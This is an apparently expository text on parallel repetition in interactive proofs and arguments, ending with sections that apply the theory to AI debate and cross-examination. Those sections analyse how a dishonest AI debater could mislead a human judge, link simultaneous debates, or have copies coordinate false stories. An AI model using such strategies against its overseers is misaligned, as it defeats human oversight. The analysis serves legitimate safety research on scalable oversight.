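The proof does not require public coins. It is enough for the verifier to be simulatable, which Håstad and colleagues define to mean that someone who knows only what the prover has seen can efficiently sample the verifier's remaining messages with the right distribution. Their theorem also covers verifiers for which this sampling works on only a noticeable fraction of the possible continuations. Random termination, a small change to the protocol, is designed to make the verifier meet this weaker condition. DD2 fails the condition because the verifier's second message opens its ciphertext, and sampling that opening would require breaking the encryption.

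A cheater doesn't have to be able to simulate the final verdict. For example, a verifier might send only random coins but use a secret key to decide whether to accept. A cheater can then continue the conversation by itself, but can't tell whether the real copy would have accepted. The same is true of three-message arguments, which is why Bellare and colleagues had to guess the verdict from the other copies.

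The 2^(−t) rule is too coarse over many rounds, because one wrong guess about whether the real copy accepts can double the probability that the cheater keeps a continuation, and the cheater has to guess again in every round. Håstad and colleagues use 2^(−νt) for a small number ν. If ν is 0.02, one more rejection lowers the probability by only about 1.4%, so assuming that the real copy accepts doesn't distort the search much. A small ν also makes the cheater more likely to keep continuations in which other copies reject, so the verifier has to run enough copies for these rejections to be a small share of the total.

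The copies don't have to proceed at the same pace. A cheating prover might finish three of them before answering the first question in a fourth. Håstad and colleagues show that their bounds still hold in this case. The single-copy cheater searches only when it is about to reply to the real verifier, and the verifier receives the same number of messages under any schedule, so the scheduling doesn't add any searches.

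Parallel repetition can also protect a public-coin verifier against resetting attacks, in which the prover returns the verifier to an earlier state and tries a different reply. According to Håstad and colleagues, Pass, Tseng and Wikström proved that enough parallel copies make any public-coin argument sound against these attacks, provided that the verifier computes its messages with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key.

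### Requiring only some of the copies to accept

The same search works against a threshold verifier. The single-copy cheater stops at the first continuation in which enough copies accept. If the threshold is 3/4, a randomly chosen copy accepts in that continuation with probability at least 3/4, so the real verifier accepts with probability close to 3/4 or higher. This contradicts a single-run soundness error of 1/2 but not one of 0.8, so the threshold has to be above the single-run soundness error.

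For public-coin arguments, Håstad and colleagues give an explicit bound. If a cheater gets at least a 1 − γ share of the k copies accepted with probability p, then a single-copy cheater passes with probability at least

1 − γ − 2√(log₂(1/p)/k) − 1/√k.

Suppose the single-run error is 1/2 and the verifier wants to keep the cheater's chance of success below one in a million. The bound requires 395 copies if every copy has to accept, and 1,578 if at least three quarters have to accept. Halving the gap between the threshold and the soundness error roughly quadruples the number of copies. An honest prover who passes each copy 90% of the time would almost never pass all 395 copies, but would almost always pass at least three quarters of 1,578.

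Impagliazzo, Jaiswal and Kabanets proved a threshold theorem for weakly verifiable puzzles. If a cheater can solve one puzzle with probability at most β, its chance of solving noticeably more than βk out of k puzzles falls exponentially with k, even though it sees all the puzzles before answering any. Jutla's *Almost Optimal Bounds for Direct Product Threshold Theorem* improved the rate to nearly the best possible.

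A website that uses a CAPTCHA can therefore allow a few mistakes and still keep programs out, as long as people do better than programs on a single puzzle.

### Why the error may stop falling at a negligible level

The proofs show only that the error becomes negligible, but the actual error might keep falling. One could hope that enough copies would always bring it below some fixed negligible amount, such as n^(−log n), which is 1/2¹⁰⁰ for n = 1,024. *Counterexamples to Hardness Amplification Beyond Negligible* (Dodis, Jain and colleagues, 2012) reports that researchers widely believed this. A survey by Goldreich, Nisan and Wigderson had called a version of it a "dream version" of hardness amplification.

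Dodis and colleagues refute the conjecture under new cryptographic assumptions. For any negligible probability chosen in advance, they construct a problem that polynomial-time attackers can't solve reliably. Yet an efficient attacker can solve any polynomial number of independent copies at once with at least that probability. Extra copies therefore reduce the error to a negligible level, consistent with the theorems, but not below the chosen probability.

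One construction uses a hash function that turns two strings into one string of fixed length. The verifier sends a random string x. The prover must return a chain of hashes, of limited length, that begins with x and combines each result with another string to produce the next. It must also return a collision, which is a different pair of strings with the same hash as one of the steps.

An attacker who faces four copies receives x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄. It builds a Merkle tree by hashing x₁ with x₂, hashing x₃ with x₄, and then hashing the two results together. Chains from all four strings end at the final hash, so a single collision there solves all four puzzles. If hashes are n bits long, a random guess collides with probability about 1/2ⁿ. This probability is the same for a million puzzles, because the tree still has only one final hash.

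Dodis and colleagues raise this probability to the chosen level by running the puzzle with shorter strings. With 100-bit hashes and a security parameter of 1,024, the guess succeeds about once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, for any number of copies. The full refutation assumes that the original puzzle takes exponential time to solve, because the shortened puzzle must still resist every polynomial-time attacker as the security parameter grows.

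The challenge is a random string and anyone can check the solution, so this puzzle is a two-message public-coin argument. Even for this simple kind of protocol, we can't replace the tight bound of s^k plus a negligible amount with s^k alone. The refutation depends on an assumption that Dodis and colleagues introduced themselves about a single fixed hash function. They support the assumption with a proof in an idealised model where the hash function is random and the attacker has received arbitrary advance information about it.

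Their other counterexample concerns digital signatures. An attacker can request signatures so that all the signers jointly generate one hard problem. Each signer reveals its secret key to anyone who presents a solution, so solving it breaks every copy. As with the Merkle tree, the attacker combines independent copies into one task whose difficulty doesn't depend on their number.

A negligible term of 1/2¹⁰⁰ makes no practical difference to a verifier who wants an error of one in a million. It matters to a designer who wants to calculate security from the number of copies alone, because the negligible term may be larger than s^k.

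### Cheaters with quantum computers

All these proofs restart the k-copy cheater from a saved state. This may be impossible if the cheater has a quantum computer, because no procedure can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring the cheater's answer can irreversibly change the state that produced it. A proof for classical cheaters therefore doesn't automatically cover quantum ones, even when the verifier and all the messages are classical.

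*Parallel Repetition for Post-Quantum Arguments* (2025) proves that parallel repetition reduces soundness error exponentially against quantum cheaters, both for public-coin arguments with any polynomial number of rounds and for three-message arguments, even those with private coins. It also proves threshold versions of both results. Bostanci and colleagues had already proved a tighter bound for three-message arguments that also applies when the messages and verifier are quantum, but they did not prove a threshold version.

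In the new proof, the single-copy cheater repairs the k-copy cheater's state instead of restarting. It estimates how likely the k-copy cheater is to win from its current state. It then tries a set of questions and, without reading the answers yet, measures only whether the k-copy cheater would still have a good chance of winning. This measurement reveals very little information, which limits how much it disturbs the state. If the chance is too low, a repair procedure from earlier research produces a new state from which the k-copy cheater wins almost as often as it did before the attempt.

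The repaired state wins about as often as the original on random questions, but it may differ from the original and may contain a record of the questions from the failed attempt. Every attempt includes the same question from the real verifier, so the k-copy cheater could eventually recognise that question and deliberately fail on it. An ordinary cheater can't do this, because a restart erases everything that happened after the saved point.

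The dummy questions mentioned earlier prevent this. The single-copy cheater draws them from the same distribution as the real question. If the k-copy cheater has a state of ℓ qubits (the quantum equivalent of bits) and has received t questions, it can barely distinguish a randomly chosen one of those questions from one it has never seen. The statistical distance between the two cases is at most √(ℓ/(2t)). For a state of 1,000 qubits, five million questions reduce this bound to 1%.

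The quantum result is weaker than the best classical one. For public-coin protocols, the exponent in the quantum bound is proportional to k/m², where k is the number of copies and m is the number of rounds. A ten-round protocol therefore needs about a hundred times as many copies as a one-round protocol with the same soundness error. Chung and Pass avoided this increase by using relative entropy, which can be summed over the rounds of a classical protocol. The direct quantum version of this addition rule is false, so their calculation doesn't work for quantum protocols.

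The need for dummy questions also limits which protocols the proof can handle, because each question has to fit the conversation so far. In a public-coin protocol, the single-copy cheater can generate them by tossing coins. In a three-message protocol, the verifier asks only one question and sends nothing before it, so there are no earlier coins to match. The method extends to protocols that use public coins in every round except the last. It does not cover protocols in which the verifier hides its coins in the first round and uses public coins afterwards, including many in which a classical computer checks the work of a quantum one.

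## Changing the protocol so that repetition works

When parallel repetition doesn't reduce a protocol's soundness error, the verifier can sometimes change the protocol before repeating it. The change makes it somewhat easier to cheat in a single run, but repetition then reduces the error. Haitner found a change that works for every interactive argument, and other researchers have found changes for two-prover games.

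### Stopping at random

Haitner changes the protocol by adding random termination. A round here means a message from the verifier and the prover's reply. In a protocol with m rounds, the verifier tosses a biased coin after each round and, with probability 1/(2m), stops and accepts. If it reaches the end without stopping, it decides as in the original protocol.

The verifier accepts whenever it randomly stops, which doesn't hurt an honest prover but does help a cheater. Suppose the protocol has four rounds and soundness error 1/2, and the verifier stops after each round with probability 1/8. The probability that it never stops is (7/8)⁴, or about 0.586. It can catch a cheater only in that case, and then it does so at least half the time, so the soundness error rises from 50% to about 71%. For any number of rounds, the chance of never stopping is at least 1/2, so random termination at most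 halves the chance of catching a cheater.

The verifier then runs many copies of the altered protocol in parallel, with separate coins for each. Haitner proved that, for any original argument whose error is not too close to 1, the error of the repeated protocol falls exponentially with the number of copies until it is negligible.

The result also covers threshold verifiers, but the threshold must account for the free passes. In the four-round example, a cheater who plays each copy separately passes about 71% of them, so the threshold must be higher than that. An honest prover that passed 90% of the original copies would now pass about 94%. The gap between the two shrinks from 40 percentage points to 23, so the verifier needs roughly three times as many copies to tell them apart.

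### Why stopping makes the future easy to sample

Like the proofs for public-coin arguments, Haitner's proof turns a k-copy cheater into a single-copy cheater that searches for winning continuations of the conversation. This search is hard when the verifier's coins are private, because the single-copy cheater can't predict the real verifier's later messages.

Random termination lets the cheater choose its reply as if the real verifier will stop at the end of the current round. A verifier that stops accepts and sends nothing more, so the cheater has no later messages to predict. It knows the coins of the simulated verifiers, so it can play out the rest of their conversations until it finds a continuation in which they all accept. It then sends the real verifier the matching reply. The real verifier will probably not stop, in which case the cheater repeats the search in the next round.

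This could go wrong if the k-copy cheater did much worse whenever the real verifier stopped. Haitner shows that this can be true for only a few of the k positions the real verifier might occupy. Suppose that in the four-round example, the attack would fail if any one of 100 verifiers stopped after the current round. The chance that none of them stops is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or less than two in a million, so the attack would almost never succeed. A k-copy cheater that wins reasonably often can therefore depend on only a few verifiers continuing. The single-copy cheater places the real verifier at random among the k copies, so it probably avoids those positions.

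### What happens to the crossing attack

*A Tight Parallel Repetition Theorem for Partially Simulatable Interactive Arguments* (Berman, Haitner and Tsfadia) explains how random termination defeats the attack on DDk. The paper doesn't work out the case of two copies of DD2, but we can adapt its explanation to that case.

DD2 has two rounds, so under Haitner's rule the verifier stops and accepts after each round with probability 1/4. This raises the error of one copy from 50% to about 72%. In the crossing attack on two copies, the cheater sends each verifier the other's ciphertext and waits for the verifiers to open both. If the first verifier stops after the first round, it never opens its ciphertext. The cheater has already sent that ciphertext in the second copy and can't open it there, so the cheater wins the second copy only if that verifier stops after the second round.

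| After the first round | Probability | Chance that the cheater wins both copies |
|---|---|---|
| Both verifiers stop | 1/16 | 1 |
| Exactly one stops | 6/16 | 1/4 |
| Neither stops | 9/16 | 17/32 |

In the last row, the cheater wins if the verifiers' bits differ, which happens half the time, or if both verifiers stop after the second round. The crossing attack now wins both copies about 46% of the time, which is worse than guessing separately in each copy, which wins both about 52% of the time. In the original DD2, the attack doubled the cheater's chance from 25% to 50%.

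The attack depends on more openings as the number of copies grows. Against twenty copies of DD20, it works only if every verifier continues past the first round, apart from a tiny chance that all of them stop at some point. Its success rate falls from 50% to about 0.16%. That is still slightly higher than the 0.14% or so from guessing separately, so the altered protocol doesn't follow the product rule exactly.

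### How quickly the error falls

Suppose the original protocol has m rounds and soundness error 1 − ε. Up to constant factors in the exponent, Haitner's theorem bounds the error of k altered copies by (1 − ε)^(εk/m⁴). Berman and colleagues improve this to (1 − ε)^(k/m), using a verifier that stops after each round with probability 1/m. For four rounds and an original error of 1/2, the new exponent is 128 times as large as Haitner's. Berman and colleagues write that the earlier bounds made parallel repetition impractical in many typical settings.

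Their theorem covers all partially simulatable protocols, which meet the weaker of the two simulation conditions that Håstad and colleagues introduced. In a δ-simulatable protocol, a cheater can sample how the verifier will continue, given that some event of probability δ occurs. For random termination, the event is that the verifier stops after the current round. If a δ-simulatable protocol has error 1 − ε, then k copies have error at most (1 − ε)^(δk/m). The bound improves to (1 − ε)^(δk) if the verifier's coins for the next round determine whether the event occurs, as they do with random termination.

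A higher chance of stopping therefore increases δ, which speeds up the decay, but it also means the verifier accepts a cheater more often without finishing its checks. The table shows the effect for a four-round protocol with original error 1/2. The theorem doesn't specify the constant in the exponent, so the last column uses 1, and its values are useful only for comparing the rows.

| Chance of stopping after each round | Error of one altered copy | Copies for an error of one in a million |
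|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 52% | about 2,110 |
| 1/8 (Haitner) | 71% | about 320 |
| 1/4 (Berman and colleagues) | 84% | about 320 |
| 1/2 | 97% | about 870 |

The best choice is close to 1/m, and moderate changes around it make little difference.

Berman and colleagues also prove that random termination can't do better than k/m in the exponent, up to a constant factor. Their example is a version of DDk in which the verifier usually accepts at once, and the parties exchange empty messages at the end to lengthen the protocol. Suppose the verifier plays DDk only 30% of the time and the protocol has 100 rounds. One run has error 85%, and random termination with probability 1/100 raises this to about 94.5%. If the errors multiplied, a cheater would pass 1,000 altered copies less than once in 10²⁴ attempts.

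The crossing attack does far better. A stop harms the attack only if it comes after a verifier sends its ciphertext and before the verifier opens it, which can happen after only one round. Each verifier has a 0.3 × 1/100 chance of both playing DDk and stopping at that point. The chance that none of the 1,000 does so is about 5%, and the attack then wins half the time, so it passes every copy about 2.5% of the time. In a longer protocol, the verifier has to spread its stops over more rounds, so fewer of them come between the sending and the opening.

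Another alteration, by Chung and Liu, avoids this loss by using fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The altered protocol keeps the original soundness error, and k copies reduce it at the ideal rate of (1 − ε)^k. But its security depends on an extra assumption about the encryption, and the parties must carry out every elementary step of the protocol on encrypted data. Berman and colleagues call the result "highly impractical" and note that it may lose other guarantees of the original protocol, such as fairness. They leave open whether any alteration can improve on random termination for all arguments without adding rounds or relying on new assumptions.

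### Questions that the verifier doesn't check

Haitner points to a precedent in Feige and Kilian's work on two-prover games, where repetition also works better when the verifier reveals less. Their change is easiest to see in a symmetric version of the earlier projection game about conditions on three variables. The verifier picks a variable and two conditions that contain it, gives each prover one of the conditions, and asks for values that satisfy it. The provers win if they give the shared variable the same value.

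In the altered game, the verifier compares the provers' answers only half the time. Otherwise it sends them unrelated conditions and accepts any answers. Each prover sees only its own condition, so it can't tell whether the verifier will compare its answer with the other prover's. Bavarian, Vidick and Yuen (2016) call this the confuse/miss-match style of repetition in *Parallel repetition via fortification*.

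The provers automatically win on unchecked questions, as they do when random termination stops the protocol early. If the symmetric game has value v, the altered game has value (1 + v)/2, so a value of 0.9 becomes 0.95. But as Moshkovitz explains in *Parallel Repetition From Fortification*, the comparisons force provers who want to win many copies to follow a consistent strategy, and the unchecked copies ensure that the strategy is consistent across most of the possible questions.

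Feige and Kilian proved that the value of k altered copies falls at least as fast as some fixed power of 1/k. Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Wigderson later used a similar alteration and proved a bound that decays exponentially in √k. To reduce the error from one in a thousand to one in a million, a verifier relying on the √k bound needs four times as many copies. With true exponential decay it would need only twice as many, and Rao's bound for projection games gives that decay without altering the game. The results for altered games have the advantage of combinatorial proofs. Kempe and Vidick also extended the method to provers with entangled particles and obtained the first general parallel repetition theorem for them.

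### Fortified games

Moshkovitz's alteration, fortification, gives a rate close to the product rule. It targets the way in which winning one copy can make another easier.

Suppose the provers play two copies, and we fix their questions and answers in copy 1. Prover 1 gives its fixed answer only when its question in copy 2 belongs to some set S, and prover 2 only when its question belongs to some set T. If they win copy 1 with those answers, copy 2 is the original game restricted to questions from S and T. In Feige's agreement game, for example, winning copy 1 can imply that prover 2 received 0 in copy 2. Both provers can then answer "prover 2 received 0" and win for certain, so ruling out half of one prover's questions raises the value from 1/2 to 1.

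A game is fortified if restrictions of this kind barely help. Bhangale, Saptharishi and colleagues (2015), in *On Fortification of Projection Games*, state the condition with two small numbers, δ and ε. Whenever S and T each contain at least a share δ of a prover's questions, the restricted game must have value at most v + ε, where v is the value of the whole game. Smaller sets may still help the provers, but there are only so many possible answers, so these sets contribute little in total. In the symmetric projection game, let A be the number of values that the verifier compares (two, if it compares true-or-false variables). If 2δA^(k−1) is at most ε, then k copies of the fortified game have value at most

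(v + ε)^k + kε.

To fortify a game, the verifier picks the questions as before but sends each prover a list that hides the real question among many others. The provers must answer every question on their lists, but the verifier checks only the answers to the real ones. Suppose one prover received a list of 1,000 random bits instead of a single bit. Even if we kept just the half of the possible lists with the most zeros, the real bit would be 0 only about 51% of the time.

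Unlike random termination, fortification doesn't make a single run easier to cheat. The provers can answer each question on a list as they would in the original game, so the value doesn't fall. It doesn't rise either, because provers in the original game could hide their questions in random lists themselves and use any strategy for the fortified game.

### The price of fortification

Completely random lists would make the game enormous, so the verifier chooses from a smaller, designed collection. In the first version of *Parallel Repetition of Fortified Games* (2014), Moshkovitz used collections called extractors. They guarantee that, even after we restrict a prover to a fraction δ of its lists, the real question is still almost uniformly distributed. Bhangale and colleagues found a counterexample showing that this guarantee isn't enough.

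The problem is that the verifier's two questions are linked. Suppose each prover has a million possible questions, each of which can occur with only three of the other prover's. Suppose the restriction to S gives one of prover 1's questions a weight of 1%, and the restriction to T gives the same weight to a linked question of prover 2. Each distribution is still within about 1% of uniform. But this pair of questions has a weight of 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand, while the other three million possible pairs have a total weight of only about three in a million. In the restricted game, the verifier therefore asks this pair about 97% of the time, and the provers can prepare for it.

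Bhangale and colleagues repaired the construction with expanders, networks so well connected that no small group of questions can become this heavy. Moshkovitz independently repaired it with stronger extractors. The repair makes the lists much longer. Their length grew with log(1/δ)/ε² in the first version, but grows with 1/(ε²δ) when expanders are used. Bhangale and colleagues also prove that any collection of lists that works must have at least about 1/(εδ) questions on each list.

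Suppose the symmetric game has value 1/2, the verifier compares true-or-false values, and the target is seven copies with an added error kε of 1%. The value of the seven copies is then at most about 1.8%, compared with 0.8% under the product rule. This requires δ to be about one in 90,000. Ignoring constant factors, each list needs about 44 billion questions, and even the lower bound is about 63 million. More copies require a smaller δ, so the verifier must fix the number of copies before fortifying the game.

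No verifier would use such lists in practice. In hardness-of-approximation proofs, however, the list length is constant when δ and ε are fixed, and Moshkovitz gives a short combinatorial proof that the error can fall below any fixed level. The list length matters again when the error has to shrink as the problem grows. Bhangale and colleagues note that their lists are too long to reproduce Dinur and Steurer's optimal result for Set Cover.

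Bavarian and colleagues extended fortification to all two-prover games. Outside projection games, the long lists cause a further problem, because the bound depends on the number of possible answers, and a list of D questions raises that number to the power D. They proved a version whose bound depends only on the number of answers in the original game. They also fortified games with more than two provers, for which nobody has proved exponential decay for all unaltered games.

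With entangled provers, the alteration can lower honest provers' chance of winning. Ordinary provers can prepare an answer to every question in advance, but entangled provers choose a measurement for each question and generally can't make all the measurements for a list at once. Bavarian and colleagues solve this by having the verifier number the questions on each list so that the two real questions have the same number. The provers share a separate set of entangled particles for each number and use the matching set for each question. The numbers don't reveal which questions are real, and Bavarian and colleagues prove that the game is still fortified.

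### Compared with running the copies in sequence

Sequential repetition needs none of these changes. For an argument with four rounds and error 1/2, twenty runs in sequence reduce the error to about one in a million, apart from any negligible term, but take 80 rounds. With random termination, the verifier needs only four rounds but must run more copies, probably hundreds if the unspecified constant in the bound is close to 1. If each round takes a tenth of a second, the sequential version takes eight seconds and the parallel one less than half a second, not counting computation. A verifier that can wait that long does less total work by running the original protocol in sequence.

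Sequential repetition also restores the product rule for two-prover games, as long as the provers cannot communicate at any point, because the verifier again draws fresh questions for each copy. But the repeated game no longer has the form that the hardness proofs need, with one question and one answer for each prover.

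## Running many debates or cross-examinations at once

So far, the verifier has had to check the prover's claim alone. In an AI debate, a second AI system helps by arguing against the claim. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way on questions too hard for people to judge directly. The judge may still side with the wrong debater, and an obvious remedy is to hold many debates on the same question at once.

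### Debate and cross-examination

In the basic form of the zero-sum game, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, receive a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then picks the winner. The proposal rests on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

A short debate can settle a question whose justification is very long, because the debaters follow only one line of disagreement. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. There are 172 primes up to 1,024, but suppose Alice claims there are 173. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and at least one count must be wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice splits that half in turn. After ten splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

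If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a polynomial-time judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class that interactive proofs with a single prover can handle. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) credits Barnes and Christiano with extending this to NEXP, the class for two provers who can't communicate with each other, by adding cross-examination.

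In cross-examination, a debater or the judge questions a separate copy of a debater, which can't see the other copies' answers. Suppose Alice's argument about a contract works only if "delivery" means leaving the warehouse in one step and reaching the customer in another. A separate copy of Alice has to define the word without knowing which step the question is about, so the copies may contradict each other. With language models, the judge can create a separate copy by running the model again or by removing earlier messages from its context, the text it reads before answering.

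### The argument for repetition

Suppose the judge holds k debates on the same question and accepts Alice's claim only if she wins all of them. The argument that this makes the judge more reliable has four premises:

- If Alice's claim is false, she misleads the judge in one debate with probability at most e.
- The judge's random choices in each debate are independent of those in the others.
- Alice gains nothing from seeing all the debates at once.
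- Bob's honest replies in one debate don't help Alice in another.

The conclusion is that Alice misleads the judge in all k debates with probability at most e^k.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) discuss repetition in one sentence, where they write that repeating a debate and taking the majority outcome widens the gap between the honest and dishonest debaters' chances of winning. They give no proof and don't specify whether the debates run in sequence or in parallel. Their theorems, like the main theorem of Irving and colleagues, concern a single debate.

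Irving and colleagues argue that letting debaters use information from earlier debates doesn't change optimal play, because each debate is a separate game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. This argument holds if the debaters are rewarded for each debate, but not if the judge combines the results into one verdict. In Feige's agreement game, linking two copies doubles the chance of winning both without changing the expected number of wins.

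### How often one debate misleads the judge

In one protocol from the 2023 paper, Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to a step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If human judgement gives a fixed, correct answer to every question, the honest side always wins a single debate, so the judge has no reason to repeat it.

People don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a protocol for uncertain judgements. Their example is a plan for reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, in which one step is to exclude studies with clear flaws. At each such step, Alice states the probability that a person would call the study flawed, and a random draw with that probability decides whether the debate counts it as flawed. Bob can stop the debate and challenge her figure. The judge then asks many people about that study and rules against Alice if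 her figure is too far off. If Bob never stops the debate, the judge accepts the result of the plan.

In this protocol, an honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5, so e is at most 2/5. Most of this error comes from the plan, which under the theorem can give the wrong result a third of the time even when Alice follows it perfectly.

By the bound we used earlier for majority votes, a majority vote over 691 independent debates is enough to reduce the chance of accepting a false claim, or of rejecting a true one, to one in a million. Requiring Alice to win every debate would be a poor rule here. With 16 independent debates, a false claim would pass less than once in a million attempts, but a true claim might pass only about once in 3,500.

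Each debate may also need many human judgements. The number doesn't grow with the length of the plan, but it does grow with the square of K, which measures how strongly small changes in people's answers can affect the result. With K = 1 and the constants printed in the paper, the judge needs about 20 million answers to settle one challenge. (The researchers also checked a version of the theorem in the proof assistant Lean, with different constants.)

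These guarantees assume that the honest debater can find a flaw if there is one. In the prime-counting debate, suppose Alice's count is wrong by one and Bob can't tell which half contains the error. If he guesses at every split, he finds the error with probability 1/1,024, so e is 1,023/1,024. Even if the product rule held exactly, the judge would need 4,714 debates to reduce the error to 1%. For primes of up to 100 digits, the judge would need about 10¹⁰⁰ debates.

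*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this difficulty, known as the obfuscated arguments problem. In one example, Alice claims that the product of two large primes is itself prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none contains a factor. A quick test tells both debaters that the number isn't prime, but neither can find the range where her argument fails.

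In this protocol, Bob gives a probability for each subclaim instead of having to find the false one. Alice picks a subclaim to debate next and predicts whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. People judge the last subclaim directly, and Alice gains only when she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error. If one of q subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob can give each a 1/q chance of being false, and Alice can't gain much by correcting him.

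For an honest Alice to win, her argument must also be stable. This means that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this has ρ = 4. Arguments in which every step is essential are much less stable, so the protocol may reject them even when they are correct.

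With q subclaims per round and d rounds, a training process needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal, whereas random guessing needs q^d. For ten subclaims, six rounds and ρ = 4, this is about 4,000 debates instead of a million, ignoring constant factors. However, Bob's computation is large. The bound on its size includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten subclaims.

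The theorem also doesn't bound Alice's chance of misleading the judge on a particular question, so it gives no error e to raise to the power k. It only bounds her average payoff over a distribution of questions. Averaging payoffs over many debates can show whether training has worked, but it doesn't make a single verdict more reliable. The theorem also constructs Bob's strategy against a fixed strategy of Alice's. If Alice starts linking debates, her strategy changes, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that Bob's old strategy will still do well against her. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, caused by the preprint's definition of stability.

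### An unlimited opponent

Suppose a bound e on the error of one debate holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. If Alice's claim is false, we can treat Bob and the judge together as one verifier, which sends Alice messages, tosses coins and decides whether she wins. Goldreich's proof of the product rule puts no limit on the verifier's computing power, so it allows Bob to be far more powerful than the judge.

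Alice is then a single unlimited prover who sees every debate. If Bob and the judge use fresh coins in each debate and base their replies only on that debate, her best chance of winning all k debates is exactly the kth power of her best chance of winning one. The threshold version of the proof covers majority votes. If Alice's claim is true and Bob is dishonest, Alice and the judge form the verifier.

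This is an inference from Goldreich's theorem, not a published theorem about debate. It supports the 2023 paper's remark about majority votes, even when the debates run in parallel, because that paper's guarantees hold against opponents with unlimited computing power.

The protocol for uncertain judgements needs one further check, because it uses cross-examination to generate random numbers. Each side supplies a number between 0 and 1, through copies that can't see the other side's number, and the debate uses the fractional part of the sum. If the honest number is random and the dishonest copy can't see it, the result is random whatever the dishonest copy answers. Seeing the other debates doesn't help the dishonest copy, since the honest numbers in those debates are independent of this one. The Lean version takes its random numbers from outside the debate, so it doesn't need separate copies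 for this step.

Bob can safely use the same fixed knowledge in every debate, because the bound e already covers an opponent who knows his whole strategy. But the product rule can fail if he reuses one random choice in all the debates. Suppose he has time to check only half of each of Alice's arguments, and she hides a false step in the first half of each. She wins all twenty debates about once in a million attempts if he picks a half at random for each debate, but in half of all attempts if he picks once and checks the same half every time.

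### Opponents with limited computing power

Some debates may be secure only because the dishonest debater can't do certain computations. Bob and the judge together are then the verifier in an interactive argument, so the known counterexamples apply.

For example, we can turn the protocol DD2 into a debate in which Alice claims to hold a secret key. Bob plays the verifier and sends an encrypted bit, and Alice must reply with an encryption of the opposite bit before either of them opens anything. The judge declares Alice the winner if she succeeds or if Bob's opening is invalid. She therefore wins against any Bob if she has the key, but only about half the time against an honest Bob if she doesn't.

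If two of these debates run at once, Alice can use the crossing attack and still win both with probability 1/2. Bob follows the rules in both debates, but his messages give Alice a ciphertext to copy and later the information she needs to open it.

Running debates in parallel can increase the error if an honest debater uses the same secret in every debate. In Protocol 1, where all copies share a secret key, running two copies in parallel raises the error from 1/2 to almost 1. Debates could have a similar weakness if Bob answers Alice's questions using information she lacks, because she could ask in one debate for what she needs in another.

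Rewriting these protocols as debates is an inference from the cryptographic results. It rules out a theorem that parallel repetition reduces the error of every debate between debaters with limited computing power. It doesn't show that simultaneous debates about a contract or a medical study would fail in the same way, and no theorem establishes that natural debates behave like these constructed protocols.

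The positive results for arguments don't settle the matter either, because they cover protocols with at most three messages and those in which the verifier sends only random coins. A natural debate may have many rounds, and Bob's replies contain reasons. Haitner's random termination is more general. If Bob and the judge run in polynomial time and share no secrets between debates, the judge could stop each debate at random and award the unfinished ones to Alice. By Haitner's theorem, enough parallel debates would then protect the judge from a dishonest Alice, provided that the acceptance threshold accounts for the unfinished debates awarded to her. To protect an honest Alice from a dishonest Bob who links the debates, the judge would need another set in which unfinished debates are awarded to Bob.

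*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols that replace the two debaters with a single prover, who convinces the judge about computations that depend on human judgement. Some are interactive proofs, for which parallel repetition follows the product rule. Others are interactive arguments, for which the effect of repetition depends on the number of messages and what the verifier hides.

### A separate copy for every debate

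With AI debaters, the judge can also prevent linking by using a new copy of each debater for every debate and keeping the copies from communicating. Then the copy of Alice in debate 1 can't forward anything from debate 2. The copies can agree on a strategy and share random choices in advance, but once we fix those choices, the results of the debates are independent. Each copy misleads the judge with probability at most e, so all k do so with probability at most e^k.

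Separating the debaters works even if they have limited computing power, and it doesn't rely on any parallel repetition theorem. It isn't strictly parallel repetition, because no single debater sees all the copies. It also requires the judge's random choices to be independent. Separating the debaters doesn't help if the same judge makes the same mistake at the end of every debate.

### Many cross-examination questions at once

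The same choice arises in cross-examination. In the simplest case, the judge sends one question to each of two separate copies of Alice and checks their answers against each other. This is a two-prover game. To repeat it, the judge could use a new pair of copies for each pair of questions or send all the questions to the same two copies.

If each repetition uses a new pair of copies, the wins are independent once we fix the copies' shared plan, so the product rule holds. If the same two copies receive all the questions, each can choose its answer to one question after seeing the other questions it receives, as the provers do in Feige's game. By Raz's theorem, the error still falls exponentially with the number of repetitions, but the guarantee gets weaker as the answers get longer.

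Free-form answers can be very long by this measure, because the bound counts every answer the copies could give, not just the likely ones. If each answer has up to 600 characters and each character takes 8 bits, a pair of answers takes 9,600 bits. Suppose the copies can pass one round of questioning half the time with a false story. Using the bounds from earlier sections, we can compare how many rounds are enough to reduce this to 1%:

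| How the judge asks the questions | Rounds that are enough |
|---|---|
| A new pair of copies for each round | 7 |
| The same two copies, with answers that form a projection game | 157 |
| The same two copies, with yes-or-no answers | 442,092 |
| The same two copies, with 600-character answers | about 2.1 billion |

The last two figures come from Holenstein's general bound and may be far more than a particular cross-examination needs. They reflect how little the theorem guarantees for long answers and don't measure how well language models would coordinate.

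Long answers matter less in a projection game, where for each answer one copy gives, at most one answer from the other wins. For example, the judge could ask one copy for a full account of an event, including the date, and the other for only the date, in a fixed format. This is a projection game if the two dates must match exactly. If the judge instead asks for an explanation and accepts any wording with the same meaning, the projection bound no longer applies, because many answers can win.

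Raz's theorem also requires two provers who each answer a single question, so it doesn't directly cover a debate in which the judge questions the same provers over several rounds. With three or more provers, nobody has proved that the soundness error decays exponentially for all games, even with one round.

### Copies that leak information

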